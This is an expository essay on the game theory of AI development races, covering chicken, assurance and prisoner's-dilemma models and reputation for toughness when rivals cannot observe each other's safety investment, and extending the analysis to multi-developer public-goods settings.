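# Reputation and Signalling in Repeated Safety Races When Rivals Cannot See Each Other's Investment

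## The game: who holds back, and what rivals can see

A safety race is a competition in which each competitor can move faster by spending less on safety, but an accident caused by any of them would hurt them all. Economists and political scientists study such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They developed much of it for arms races and nuclear crises, and have more recently applied it to the companies and states that develop artificial intelligence. Reputation matters because the same rivals meet repeatedly, so each one's actions change what the others expect it to do next.

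Two AI developers each have a new model ready every few months. Each time, a developer must either *press on* by releasing the model now or *hold back* by paying for more safety work first. Neither can inspect the other, so each sees only its rival's products and perhaps a published safety report, and must guess at the rest.

The table gives what each outcome is worth, the row developer's payoff first.

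| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Press on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both developers hold back, they share a fairly safe market and get 3 each. A developer that presses on alone takes the lead and gets 4, while its careful rival gets 2. If both press on, the danger to everyone outweighs what either could win, and each gets 1.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by pressing on. Mutual pressing on is not one either, because either developer could move from 1 to 2 by holding back. The two outcomes in which one developer presses on and the other holds back are equilibria, because the first already has its best payoff, 4, and the second would fall from 2 to 1 if it pressed on too.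 Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers steer at each other and the first to swerve loses face. Ward (1987), in *The Risks of a Reputation for Toughness*, treats this pair of equilibria as the game's most crucial feature, because if one player can commit itself to pressing on, the other's best reply is to give way.

There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random. If the rival presses on with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 3 − *q*, and pressing on is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*. The two are equal at *q* = 1/2, so each developer presses on half the time and earns 2.5 on average. Both press on, which is the worst outcome for each, in one round out of four. The developers need not randomise deliberately. Each may decide on private grounds, such as how its last tests went, and the decision looks random to a rival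 who cannot see those grounds.

### Which game a race is

Chicken is one of several games that could describe the race, and changing a single payoff turns it into another. If the payoff for holding back alone falls from 2 to 0, so that the careful developer is ruined when its rival presses on, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma. Pressing on is then the better choice whatever the rival does (4 against 3, 1 against 0), so both press on and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. If the payoff for pressing on alone also falls, from 4 to 2, the game becomes the assurance game, or stag hunt. Each developer then wants to do what its rival does, and both will hold back and get 3 if each is confident enough that the other will hold back.

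| Game | Both hold back | Press on alone | Hold back alone | Both press on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Assurance | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmony | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

Chicken and assurance therefore differ in two places. Changing only the payoff for pressing on alone in the original table to 1.5 produces harmony, where holding back is best whatever the rival does. In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, the political scientist Oye (1985) advised analysts to consider harmony when states cooperate, and deadlock when they fight, before turning to more interesting games. In deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual conflict to mutual restraint, so cooperation would not benefit both.

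The type of game a race creates depends mostly on how large the shared risk is and whether one actor's restraint lowers it. For example, let mutual restraint be worth 0. A developer that presses on alone wins a prize of 4, and two that press on split it. Suppose each developer that presses on adds its own danger, costing both sides 3 in expectation. Pressing on alone then yields 4 − 3 = 1, holding back alone yields −3, and pressing on together yields 2 − 6 = −4. This is a game of chicken, in which a developer facing a reckless rival still does better to hold back, because its restraint removes half of the danger. Now suppose, with the same prize and risk, that the first developer to press on brings the whole danger and the second adds none. Pressing on together then yields 2 − 3 = −1, which is better than the −3 from holding back alone, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the expected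 loss rises from 3 to 5, the chicken game becomes harmony and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

Most published models of AI races assume that restraint by one side alone does not help. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The first to reach artificial general intelligence gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) exceeds *c*, and a coordination game (the assurance case) when *c* is larger. It cannot be a game of chicken, because once the rival has accelerated, both countries lose *c* anyway,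 and accelerating too raises a country's chance of being first from *x* to one half.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar division by assuming that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. By its calculation, the race becomes an assurance game once the probability of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + |*D*|), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the value of the catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%. In a reply to a comment, the author adds that if a loser's misaligned system could also cause the catastrophe, the race can become a harmony game when the risk is high. It can also become a game of chicken in that case, because when a second reckless developer makes matters worse, giving way to the first may be less bad than competing.

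A third set of assumptions gives restraint a partial effect. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), the winner's safety policy determines the chance of disaster, so a state that pauses makes the world safer only if it still wins. They compute two thresholds for each state, one for pausing when the rival pauses and one for pausing when the rival races. Suppose two states are equal, the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about who would win, and a racing winner brings a 15% risk of disaster. Their formulas then imply that a state will match a rival's pause once it weighs the catastrophe at about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, but will pause against a racing rival only at about 8.9 times. They call the region between those values Trust, and it is the assurance game again. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*,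 also treat the race between states as an assurance game. They argue that if superintelligence would decide military supremacy, racing for it brings risks of great-power war and loss of control that states focused on survival should want to avoid together.

Developers' public statements do not settle which game they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. The paper interprets this to mean that each firm would slow down if and only if its rivals did, as in an assurance game. But players in chicken and in the prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, and enforcement matters most when players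 are tempted to cheat, a temptation that is absent in an assurance game.

Probably no single game fits every decision. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A race looks more like chicken when the hazard grows with each careless release, as with misuse of widely available models, than when the first sufficiently powerful system creates the hazard by itself. The analysis below uses chicken as the base case because the argument for looking reckless is strongest there, but conclusions that depend on chicken may fail in an assurance game such as stag hunt.

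### Repetition and the trigger threat

In a single round of chicken, nothing keeps the two developers at 3, 3, but repeating the game can. A payoff in the next round counts for δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. A low δ may reflect impatience, or a good chance that the race ends before the next round.

Suppose both developers follow a rule of holding back as long as both have always held back. If one presses on, they switch permanently to the equilibrium in which that developer holds back and the other presses on. A developer that keeps to the rule earns 3 in every round, while one that breaks it earns 4 once and 2 in every later round. The discounted average payoff is 3 for keeping the rule and 4(1 − δ) + 2δ = 4 − 2δ for breaking it. Keeping the rule is therefore at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

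The punishment has to be one that both sides would actually carry out. In chicken, a threat to press on forever, whatever the offender does, is not credible, because if the offender also keeps pressing on, the punisher earns only 1 and would do better to give in and take 2. Moving to the equilibrium where both choose at random and earn 2.5 is a credible but milder punishment, and it sustains restraint only if δ is at least 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma of the table, the threat to press on forever is credible and works from δ = 1/3 upwards. Restraint can therefore require more patience in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, even though chicken looks like the gentler game because one side always has a reason to give in.

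Abraham and colleagues analyse a trigger strategy in which both countries accelerate permanently after any breach. Their race ends when somebody reaches general intelligence, so the probability that a round passes without this happening plays the role of patience. Cooperation is stable if that probability is high enough and steady development yields more before the race ends than mutual acceleration does. The threat deters less as the end approaches. If everyone knows in advance which round is the last, cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma unravels completely, because nobody holds back in the last round, so nobody has a reason to in the one before, and so on back to the first. In Chicken, cooperation can survive a known last round because the game has two lopsided equilibria, each favouring a different developer. Sufficiently patient developers can hold back until the final rounds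 and then take turns at getting 4, with any earlier offender losing its turn.

Every version of the threat assumes that a breach will be discovered. Reciprocity depends on the ability to tell cooperation from defection, which Oye calls "recognition". Under the rule that gives δ = 1/2, the punisher's payoff rises from 3 to 4, so each developer would profit from a finding that the other had cheated. This does no harm if both see the same facts, but if each must report what it believes the other spent on safety, neither report deserves much trust.

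### Types, updating and reputation

A trigger deters through what will happen later, while reputation depends on doubt about whom one is facing. Game theorists represent this doubt with *types*, which are fixed hidden characteristics that govern how a player acts. A tough type always presses on, whatever its rival does. A type with unconditional restraint always holds back. A type with conditional restraint holds back as long as it believes its rival is doing the same, and otherwise presses on. An ordinary player has the payoffs in the table and chooses whatever serves it best. A player's reputation for being a given type is the probability that others assign to its being that type after they watch it play.

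Bayes' rule determines how a developer should update its belief about its rival. Suppose the developer begins with a 10% belief that the rival is tough and a 90% belief that it is ordinary, and expects an ordinary rival to press on half the time. Out of 100 such rivals, all 10 tough ones and 45 of the 90 ordinary ones would press on, so if the rival presses on, the belief that it is tough rises to 10 out of 55, or 18%. A second, third and fourth round of pressing on raise it to 31%, 47% and 64%. A single round of holding back reduces it to zero, because a tough rival never holds back.

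These beliefs change what the developer should do. If it sees an 18% chance that the rival is tough, it expects the rival to press on with a probability of about 59%. Holding back is then worth 2.41 and pressing on 2.23, so the developer holds back. An ordinary rival gains when the developer holds back, so it has a motive to press on more than half the time to pass for tough. The more often ordinary rivals do this, the weaker the evidence of toughness each time a rival presses on.

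Rivals can learn a developer's type only from evidence that one type would produce more often than another. If careful and careless developers release similar products on similar dates, the releases give a rival who sees a 10% chance that a developer is careful no reason to change that estimate, however many rounds go by.

### Four things a rival may not see

The most obvious investment that rivals cannot see is safety spending, which covers the staff, computing power and months that go into testing and repair. *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, treats safety separately from capability. According to the summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor in that model picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that it avoids disaster if it wins, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Since safety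 work slows a competitor down, a gifted developer that took care and a weaker one that cut corners may finish the same product in the same month. In the repeated race modelled in *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe development is discovered only with some probability in each round, and a team that is caught earns nothing because its products go unused. When that probability is low, a clean record is weak evidence that a team has developed safely.

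In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms choose only their speed, which is how fast they are advancing at the moment and can range from a full pause to full speed. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A rival that observes this capability only occasionally learns the firm's average speed between observations and can easily miss a sprint that has just begun.

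Capability is how far a developer has got, and a laboratory's best internal model may be well ahead of anything it sells. Fudenberg and Koh also study this case. In their model, each firm knows its own current progress but, until deployment, sees its rival's only after a fixed lag. More secrecy need not mean more racing. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that states unsure of who is ahead would find a mutual pause easier to sustain. They base this on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's results and have not yet modelled it.

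A developer's intentions are what it will do next and under what conditions. They depend on its type and on how it values the outcomes, including how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks. If they do not, one may be playing chicken while the other, which thinks the danger is small, is playing a prisoner's dilemma and will continue whatever it observes. *Racing to Ruin* distinguishes transparency, the speed at which a firm learns that its rival has stopped, from trust, the firm's belief that its rival is rational and not of a type that never stops. Even full access to a rival's accounts, computing logs and unreleased models would not show whether it held back this year from conviction or because it was behind and had nothing worth releasing.

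## Reputation for toughness between two rivals

The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy in the 1960s, argued that a player in the game of chicken can make its rival yield by giving up its own freedom to choose. If one driver visibly disables his steering, only the other driver can prevent the crash. This works only if the first driver cannot undo the move, and the second learns of it in time and can still swerve. If both disable their steering at the same moment, they crash.

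Of the four games in the previous section, only chicken rewards this kind of commitment. A developer that committed to pressing on would get 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and in the assurance game, because its rival would press on too. In harmony it would get 1.5 instead of the 3 it could have had.

An AI developer can rarely bind itself to pressing on. It can announce a release date, but it can still postpone, and would do better to postpone if its rival pressed on. A reputation for toughness may substitute for a binding commitment. The developer remains able to hold back, but presses on so consistently that its rival doubts it would ever do so. Game theorists at first had trouble explaining why such a record would influence a rational rival.

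### Why a small doubt changes play

The difficulty comes from a game Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store operates in many towns and faces one potential competitor in each, one after another. If a competitor enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. A price war resembles a round in which both developers press on, because the chain loses money now and gains only if the war makes later rivals give way.

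The chain's reason to fight early entrants is to deter later ones. In the last town there are no later entrants, so the chain will share the market and the last competitor will enter. Fighting in the town before therefore deters no one, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town, just as it rules out cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) traces this result to common knowledge: everyone knows that sharing is most profitable for the chain, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Even a competitor that had watched the chain fight every earlier entrant would therefore expect it to share the market.

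Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, made competitors uncertain about the chain's motives. In their version, the chain earns *a* (more than 1) in a town where nobody enters, 0 where it shares the market and −1 where it fights. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out, *b* if it enters and the chain shares, and *b* − 1 if it enters and the chain fights, with *b* between 0 and 1. Competitors believe, with some small probability *p*, that this chain enjoys fighting. They cannot see whether it does, but they see everything it has done.

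An ordinary chain can now pass for one that enjoys fighting. In equilibrium, a competitor stays out if *p* is greater than *b*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of towns remaining, including its own. Suppose *b* is 1/2 and *p* is 10%. Competitors stay out as long as at least four towns remain, because 1/16 is less than 10%. With three towns left, the threshold rises to 1/8, so the next competitor enters, and an ordinary chain fights it with probability 1/3. Out of 100 chains, the 10 that enjoy fighting and 30 of the 90 ordinary ones would fight, so a fight raises the believed probability that the chain enjoys fighting from 10% to 25%. The next competitor is then indifferent between entering and staying out. If the chain shares instead, everyone knows that it is ordinary, and all the remaining competitors enter. Even if *p* is only one in a thousand, competitors stay out as long as at least ten towns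 remain.

This threat works partly because a single peaceful response destroys the reputation, which gives even an ordinary chain a strong reason never to respond peacefully early on. The chain must also be patient. Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary chain gives in to the first entrant if its discount factor is below 1/(*a* + 1). In the race, an extra round in which both developers press on lowers a developer's payoff by 1 compared with giving way, and each later round in which its rival gives way raises its payoff by 2. The same calculation then gives a minimum discount factor of 1/3, even if one round of fighting is enough to convince the rival.

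Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result by assuming a different kind of doubt. Their established firm usually loses money by fighting, but entrants think it might be following a simple rule, either to fight every time or to share the market every time. As these doubts shrink towards zero, the probability that a fight takes place also falls to zero, but the probability that fighting would deter entry stays above a fixed level. A firm can therefore have a strong reputation for toughness in a market where nobody has seen a fight, which makes such reputations hard to detect from the record.

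If a tiny doubt can change the outcome so much, the result may depend mostly on which doubt the analyst chooses. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a well-chosen doubt could produce almost any result, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a theorem to that effect in 1986. A persuasive theory of toughness would therefore have to hold whatever other types the rival thinks possible.

### How long a short-lived rival can resist

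*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives such a result for a patient player whose opponents each play only once. In the race, these opponents might be a series of start-ups that each launch one product after studying the developer's full record.

Given the payoffs of the race, a short-lived rival resists only if it thinks the developer will press on with a probability of at most 1/2. Suppose rivals begin with a 1% belief that the developer is tough. When the developer presses on, Bayes' rule divides this belief by the probability the rival had given to pressing on, so the belief at least doubles if the rival resisted. Six doublings take it from 1% to 64%, and a seventh would take it past 100%, which is impossible. So a developer that always presses on will meet resistance in at most six rounds.

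For any prior belief μ and threshold π, the number of such rounds cannot exceed ln μ / ln π. Here that is ln 0.01 / ln 0.5, or about 6.6, so there can be at most six. *Reputation*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Manea (2016), gives a proof along these lines. The developer does worst if all the resistance comes at the start, when it matters most. It then earns 1 in each of those six rounds and 4 in every later one, a discounted average of 1 + 3δ⁶. The table applies the same formula to other priors.

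| Rivals' initial belief in toughness | Most rounds of resistance | Guaranteed average, δ = 0.95 | Guaranteed average, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| 1% | 6 | 3.21 | 3.82 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 2.89 | 3.74 |

Making the initial belief a hundred times smaller adds only six rounds of resistance. The guarantee also holds in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types rivals consider possible, so it does not depend on hand-picked doubts. Manea contrasts this with a game in which everyone knows the developer is ordinary. In that game, patience allows a wide range of equilibrium payoffs, which in the race would start just above 2.

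The result depends on rivals seeing each action correctly, an assumption that a later section drops. It also depends on rivals caring only about the current round, which fits small entrants better than two leading laboratories that expect to compete for years.

### What people do in the entry game

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, tested the one-sided theory on people recruited through a laboratory at Princeton University. Each defender met either four or eight entrants in turn. One third of defenders were of a committed type that earned more by fighting, and entrants knew this proportion but not which defenders were committed. An uncommitted defender earned 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 for backing down and 70 for fighting. Entrants saw how the defender had treated every earlier challenger. Participants played the sequence four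 times for money.

According to the theory, uncommitted defenders with eight entrants ahead of them should fight any of the first three that challenge, and those three should stay out. With only four entrants, defenders have fewer later entrants to deter, so they should back down more often, and about 36% of entrants should challenge in each period.

The participants departed from this pattern. More than 80% of first entrants challenged in the four-entrant game, as did most in the eight-entrant game. Most uncommitted defenders backed down against the first entrant, and those facing eight entrants fought 24 percentage points less often than those facing four, the opposite of the prediction. Defenders then fought too often against later entrants, continuing until the second-last one, when little remained to protect. Experience brought play somewhat closer to the prediction, but after four repetitions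 uncommitted defenders facing eight entrants still backed down against the first about half the time.

Defenders' reputations affected entry, since entrants challenged much more often after seeing a defender back down. Defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that period but more afterwards. In a separate single-round version, uncommitted defenders chose to fight only 8% of the time, so most of the fighting in the repeated game was probably done to build a reputation rather than out of a taste for conflict.

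The main limit on reputation-building was defenders' willingness to invest in it. Nearly half never tried, and several explained afterwards that they had simply chosen the option worth 160 each time. Tingley and Walter warn against inferring how state leaders decide from how undergraduates do, and the same caution applies to company boards. Their design also favoured reputation-building, since entrants had a complete and accurate record and knew the true share of committed defenders. Unlike two competing AI developers, the entrants had no reputations of their own to protect.

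### A rival with a future of its own

A long-lived rival may resist even when it is nearly sure the developer will press on. It might do so to test the developer, to build its own reputation, or because it expects to suffer later if it gives way now.

Fear of punishment can undermine a reputation that looks as though it should succeed. Schmidt's 1992 working paper, *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, gives an example in which two players earn the most by coordinating. The first player would like to commit to an action that earns it 10 when the second coordinates, but the second makes the wrong reply in one round out of twenty, so the first averages only 9.5. The second player does this because it thinks the first may be an unusual type that would respond to unexpected cooperation by punishing it forever. The threat works because the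 second player already earns a high payoff, which it could lose.

In chicken, a rival that gives way has much less to fear. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff that others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. If a developer always presses on, its rival can still get 2 by holding back. This is the rival's minimax payoff, because nothing the developer does can push a sensible rival lower. So the action the developer would most like to commit to is also the one that hurts its rival most. Schmidt (1993), in the published version of the paper, calls this a game of *conflicting interests*. He proves that in such a game, any positive prior probability of a tough type guarantees a sufficiently patient player at least its commitment payoff (4 here) in the limit.

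A rival that presses on while the developer also presses on gets 1, when it could have had 2 by holding back. It will accept that loss only if it expects the developer to hold back soon enough to make up for it. Since the rival can gain at most 2 per round later, the first chance to recover the loss must come within 2 rounds if the discount factor is 0.5, within 28 if it is 0.9, and within 527 if it is 0.99. Each time the developer presses on in a round when the rival hoped it might hold back, the rival's belief that the developer is tough rises noticeably. As before, this can happen only a limited number of times.

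The limit gets longer as the rival becomes more patient. For any given patience of the rival, some degree of patience gives the developer nearly 4, but it may have to be far greater than the rival's. Schmidt reports that if both players become more patient at comparable speeds, some equilibria leave the first player well short of its commitment payoff. This makes sense, since two equally placed developers cannot both get 4. A developer has the advantage if it is much more patient than its rival or starts with a much stronger reputation. In the AI race, patience might depend on how long a company can operate before it needs new investors, though secure funding would not make the company much more patient if it expected the race to end soon.

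### When both sides want to look tough

Suppose now that each developer sees a 1% chance that the other is tough, and that the two are otherwise alike. The trigger rule of the previous section, under which ordinary developers hold back as long as both have always done so, is the simplest route to mutual restraint, but it is no longer an equilibrium. If only tough developers pressed on in the first round, doing so once would convince the rival that it faced a tough type, and the rival would give way from then on. An ordinary developer could therefore get 4 in every round by pressing on, but only 3 by keeping to the rule.

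Kreps and Wilson analysed the case where the chain and a single repeated competitor are uncertain about each other. The result is a *war of attrition*, a contest in which both sides take losses while they continue and the one that stays longer wins. Whoever gives in first is exposed as ordinary and loses for the rest of the game. They note that such a war requires both sides to be uncertain and to have a long-term stake. When the chain faces a series of identical competitors that each play only once, a weak first competitor nearly always stays out because it has little reason to bluff.

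Their central condition gives the rate of concession in the race. Let rounds be short, and let *r* be the discount rate per round, so that an *r* of 5% corresponds roughly to a δ of 0.95. An ordinary developer that has pressed on so far must be indifferent between giving way now and waiting a little longer. Waiting costs it 1 per round, the difference between 2 and 1. If the rival gives way, the developer gains 2 in every later round, which is worth 2/*r* today. When λ is the probability per round that the rival gives way, indifference requires

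λ × 2/*r* = 1, so λ = *r*/2.

Each developer's chance of giving way in any round is thus half the discount rate. If *r* is 5%, that chance is 2.5%, and the fight lasts about 20 rounds on average. More patient developers fight longer because winning is worth more to them.

On average, the two developers gain nothing by fighting. Each is always indifferent between continuing and giving way, so each expects an average payoff of 2, the same as if it gave way in the first round. After discounting, about half of the race's weight falls on rounds in which both press on and get 1 each. The other half falls on the period after one gives way, when that developer gets 2 and its rival gets 4. Each would have averaged 3 if both had held back, or 2.5 if both had chosen at random every round. These figures assume that the race continues whatever happens. A disaster serious enough to end it would eliminate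 the later rounds for which both were fighting.

The longer both developers hold out, the more likely each looks to be tough. The belief that a developer is tough grows at the concession rate, so at 2.5% per round it takes about 184 rounds to rise from 1% to certainty, by which time every ordinary developer has given way. Both beliefs must reach certainty at the same time, since otherwise an ordinary developer would be fighting an opponent it knew would never give way.

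This condition makes small initial differences very important. If one developer is thought 2% likely to be tough and the other 1%, the second must give way immediately with probability 1/2. If it does not, the belief that it is tough doubles to 2% and the two continue on equal terms. The stronger developer's expected payoff rises from 2 to 3. A difference in patience has an even larger effect. If both start at 1% but one has a discount rate of 10% and the other 5%, the patient developer's reputation grows twice as fast, because each must give way at half its opponent's discount rate to keep that opponent indifferent. The impatient developer can keep up only by starting from 10%, so it must give way at once with probability 90%. Being twice as patient therefore gives the patient developer an expected payoff of 3.8, which is a milder form of Schmidt's point about relative patience.

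Abreu and Gul (2000) found the same kind of contest in bargaining. In their model, two people divide a dollar, and either may be a type that never lowers a fixed demand. Barbieri and Serena, in *All-in Fighting*, describe how ordinary bargainers in this model copy the stubborn ones until somebody concedes, with the only loss coming from delay. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, find wars of attrition in a setting closer to safety spending, where two players repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a public good. Each may be normal or "greedy", meaning that it places more value on what it would keep. Greedy players are free to contribute but refuse because it suits them. So a rival that honestly thinks the danger is small would be enough for a war of attrition between developers, even if no developer would press on mechanically.

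The conclusion that both sides lose from the fight also holds when players can choose how hard to fight. Barbieri and Serena model a sequence of battles, each for a prize of 1. The highest effort wins, and each player's effort is subtracted from their payoff, win or lose. Some players are automatons that always exert an effort of 1. An ordinary player that does the same looks like an automaton, but any smaller effort permanently reveals that it is ordinary.

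One worked example has two players, three battles and a 1/8 chance that each player is an automaton. In the first battle, an ordinary player goes all-in with probability 3/7. If both go all-in, each pays 1 for a 1/2 chance of winning a prize worth 1, an expected loss of 1/2, and the belief that each is an automaton rises to 1/4. In the second battle, each ordinary player goes all-in again with probability 1/3, which would raise the belief to 1/2. Ordinary players never go all-in in the last battle, because they have no later battle in which to use the reputation. On average, two ordinary players together spend 8/7 in the first battle, more than the prize is worth, and neither expects to gain anything over the three battles.

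Once only one player still has the reputation, the exposed player makes no effort half the time, total spending falls below the value of the prize, and the player with the reputation can expect to gain 1/2. But about a third of the time, two ordinary players both make less than full effort in the first battle and expose themselves together, so the war has no winner. The chance of meeting a real automaton also limits how long the fight can last. With these starting beliefs, ordinary players would stop making full effort against each other after seven periods, however many battles remained.

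Models of battles for a fixed prize leave out the shared danger of a safety race, where a developer is harmed by its rival's recklessness as well as by losing. They do suggest that a race is most dangerous while both developers might still be tough, and less dangerous once one has given way, although the other keeps pressing. In the war of attrition, an ordinary developer that wanted to return to 3, 3 would have to hold back first, and its rival would take that as proof that it was safe to keep pressing.

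## Toughness when several actors must contribute

In a two-player game of chicken, a driver who sees that the other will not swerve knows that swerving will prevent the crash. A developer with several rivals cannot be as sure that giving way will prevent an accident, because a third developer may still press on and cause one. The political scientist Hugh Ward explored this difference in *The Risks of a Reputation for Toughness* and concluded that with more than two players, or with contributions of variable size, a stronger reputation for toughness can make others less willing to hold back. Players who follow the two-player advice to build such a reputation may then lose vital goods such as security or a stable environment.

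### Public goods as chicken

A *public good* benefits people whether or not they helped provide it. Safety in a race is one, since careless developers also benefit when others prevent an accident. In their 1982 article *Chickens, Whales and Lumpy Goods*, Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward set out alternatives to the prisoner's dilemma, which analysts had often used to model public goods. The main alternative was chicken. Many public goods are lumpy, meaning a group gets nothing until its members make some minimum effort. A whale stock, for example, may recover only if enough whaling nations cut their catch. A nation may find it worthwhile to cut its catch if that would be enough to reach the minimum, but each would prefer that others make the needed cuts.

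*Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an example with two fishermen. Each earns 10, but will earn only 2 if foreign trawlers enter their waters. Either can keep the trawlers out by lobbying the government, at a cost of 4. A fisherman would rather lobby alone and keep 6 than let the trawlers in, but he would prefer to keep 10 while the other lobbies. In the mixed equilibrium, where each decides at random whether to lobby, nobody lobbies in one case out of nine and each averages 7.33. They would average 8 if they tossed a coin to decide who lobbies.

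The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a public good to pay for all of it. Many industries seem to fit, because one large firm would profit from lobbying even if it paid the whole bill. Ward points out that if several firms are each willing to pay alone, they are playing chicken over which of them does. A concentrated industry therefore won't necessarily get its lobbying done.

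The fishermen's game extends easily to larger groups in which one contributor is enough. FAO notes that there are then as many equilibria without randomising as there are players, and in each a different player contributes for everybody. If the game repeats, a player may refuse to contribute for many rounds in order to look tough and make somebody else contribute. The two-player argument for toughness therefore also applies to these groups, but it has problems when one contribution is not enough.

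### The chance of being pivotal

Suppose three developers each choose in every round whether to hold back or press on. If enough of them hold back, they prevent a serious accident and every developer gains *b*, including any that pressed on. Each developer that holds back loses *c*, even if the accident happens. Developer 1 thinks that developers 2 and 3 will press on with independent probabilities *p*₂ and *p*₃. Developer 2 has a reputation for toughness if *p*₂ is high, and developer 3 has one if *p*₃ is high.

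Developer 1 is *pivotal* if its choice decides whether the group prevents the accident. If it is not pivotal, holding back lowers its payoff by *c* without affecting whether the accident happens. It should therefore hold back only if *b* times its probability of being pivotal exceeds *c*. That probability depends on how many developers must hold back.

| How many must hold back | Developer 1 is pivotal if | Probability | Effect of a higher *p*₂ on developer 1 |
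|---|---|---|---|
| One | both others press on | *p*₂*p*₃ | more willing to hold back |
| Two | exactly one other presses on | *p*₂(1 − *p*₃) + *p*₃(1 − *p*₂) | depends on *p*₃ |
| All three | neither of the others presses on | (1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃) | less willing to hold back |

If *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, developer 1 holds back when its chance of being pivotal is above 40%. When one developer is enough and *p*₃ is 0.8, raising *p*₂ from 0.3 to 0.9 lifts the expected benefit of holding back from 2.4 to 7.2, so developer 2's toughness succeeds in making developer 1 switch from pressing on to holding back. When all three must hold back and *p*₃ is 0.1, raising *p*₂ from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts the expected benefit from 7.2 to 0.9. Nobody can take developer 2's place, so developer 1 only concludes from its toughness that holding back is useless. Strictly, the game in which all three must hold back is no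 longer chicken, since no developer can safely leave holding back to the others.

In the middle case, developer 2's reputation for toughness makes developer 1 more willing to hold back if developer 3 looks careful, but less willing if developer 3 also looks tough. The probability of this case can be rewritten as *p*₃ + *p*₂(1 − 2*p*₃), which rises with *p*₂ if *p*₃ is below one half and falls if *p*₃ is above one half. If *p*₃ is 0.1, raising *p*₂ from 0.2 to 0.9 lifts the expected benefit from 2.6 to 8.2, and developer 1 starts to hold back once *p*₂ passes 0.375. If *p*₃ is 0.8, raising *p*₂ from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts the expected benefit from 6.2 to 2.6, and developer 1 stops holding back once *p*₂ passes two thirds.

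The reversal happens because developer 2's toughness changes the game the other two play. If developer 2 were certain to hold back, only one of the others would need to do the same, and developers 1 and 3 would be playing chicken over which one it should be. If developer 2 is certain to press on, both of the others must hold back. They get 6 each if both do and nothing if neither does, while one that holds back alone loses 4. This is an assurance game, and developer 1 will hold back only if it thinks the probability that developer 3 will too is above 40%.

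Toughness can therefore lower a developer's average payoff even when it sometimes works. Suppose the three developers can take turns, each holding back in two rounds out of three and averaging 7.33 per round. If developer 2 always presses on and the other two hold back every time, developer 2 gets 10 per round and they get 6 each. If they stop holding back, all three get 0. Developer 2 does better than it would by taking turns only if the others prevent the accident in more than 73% of rounds.

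### Larger groups

The same reasoning works for any number of developers. Suppose *k* out of *n* must hold back, and look at the *n* − 2 developers other than 1 and 2. If *k* − 1 of these hold back, developer 1 is pivotal only when developer 2 presses on. If *k* − 2 of them hold back, developer 1 is pivotal only when developer 2 holds back too. Toughness thus encourages developer 1 when the first situation is more likely than the second. If each of these developers holds back with probability *q*, independently of the rest, this requires

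*q* > (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1).

With five developers, the condition gives the following thresholds.

| How many of five must hold back | Developer 2's toughness encourages developer 1 if each of the other three holds back with a probability |
|---|---|
| One | above 0% |
| Two | above 25% |
| Three | above 50% |
| Four | above 75% |
| Five | never |

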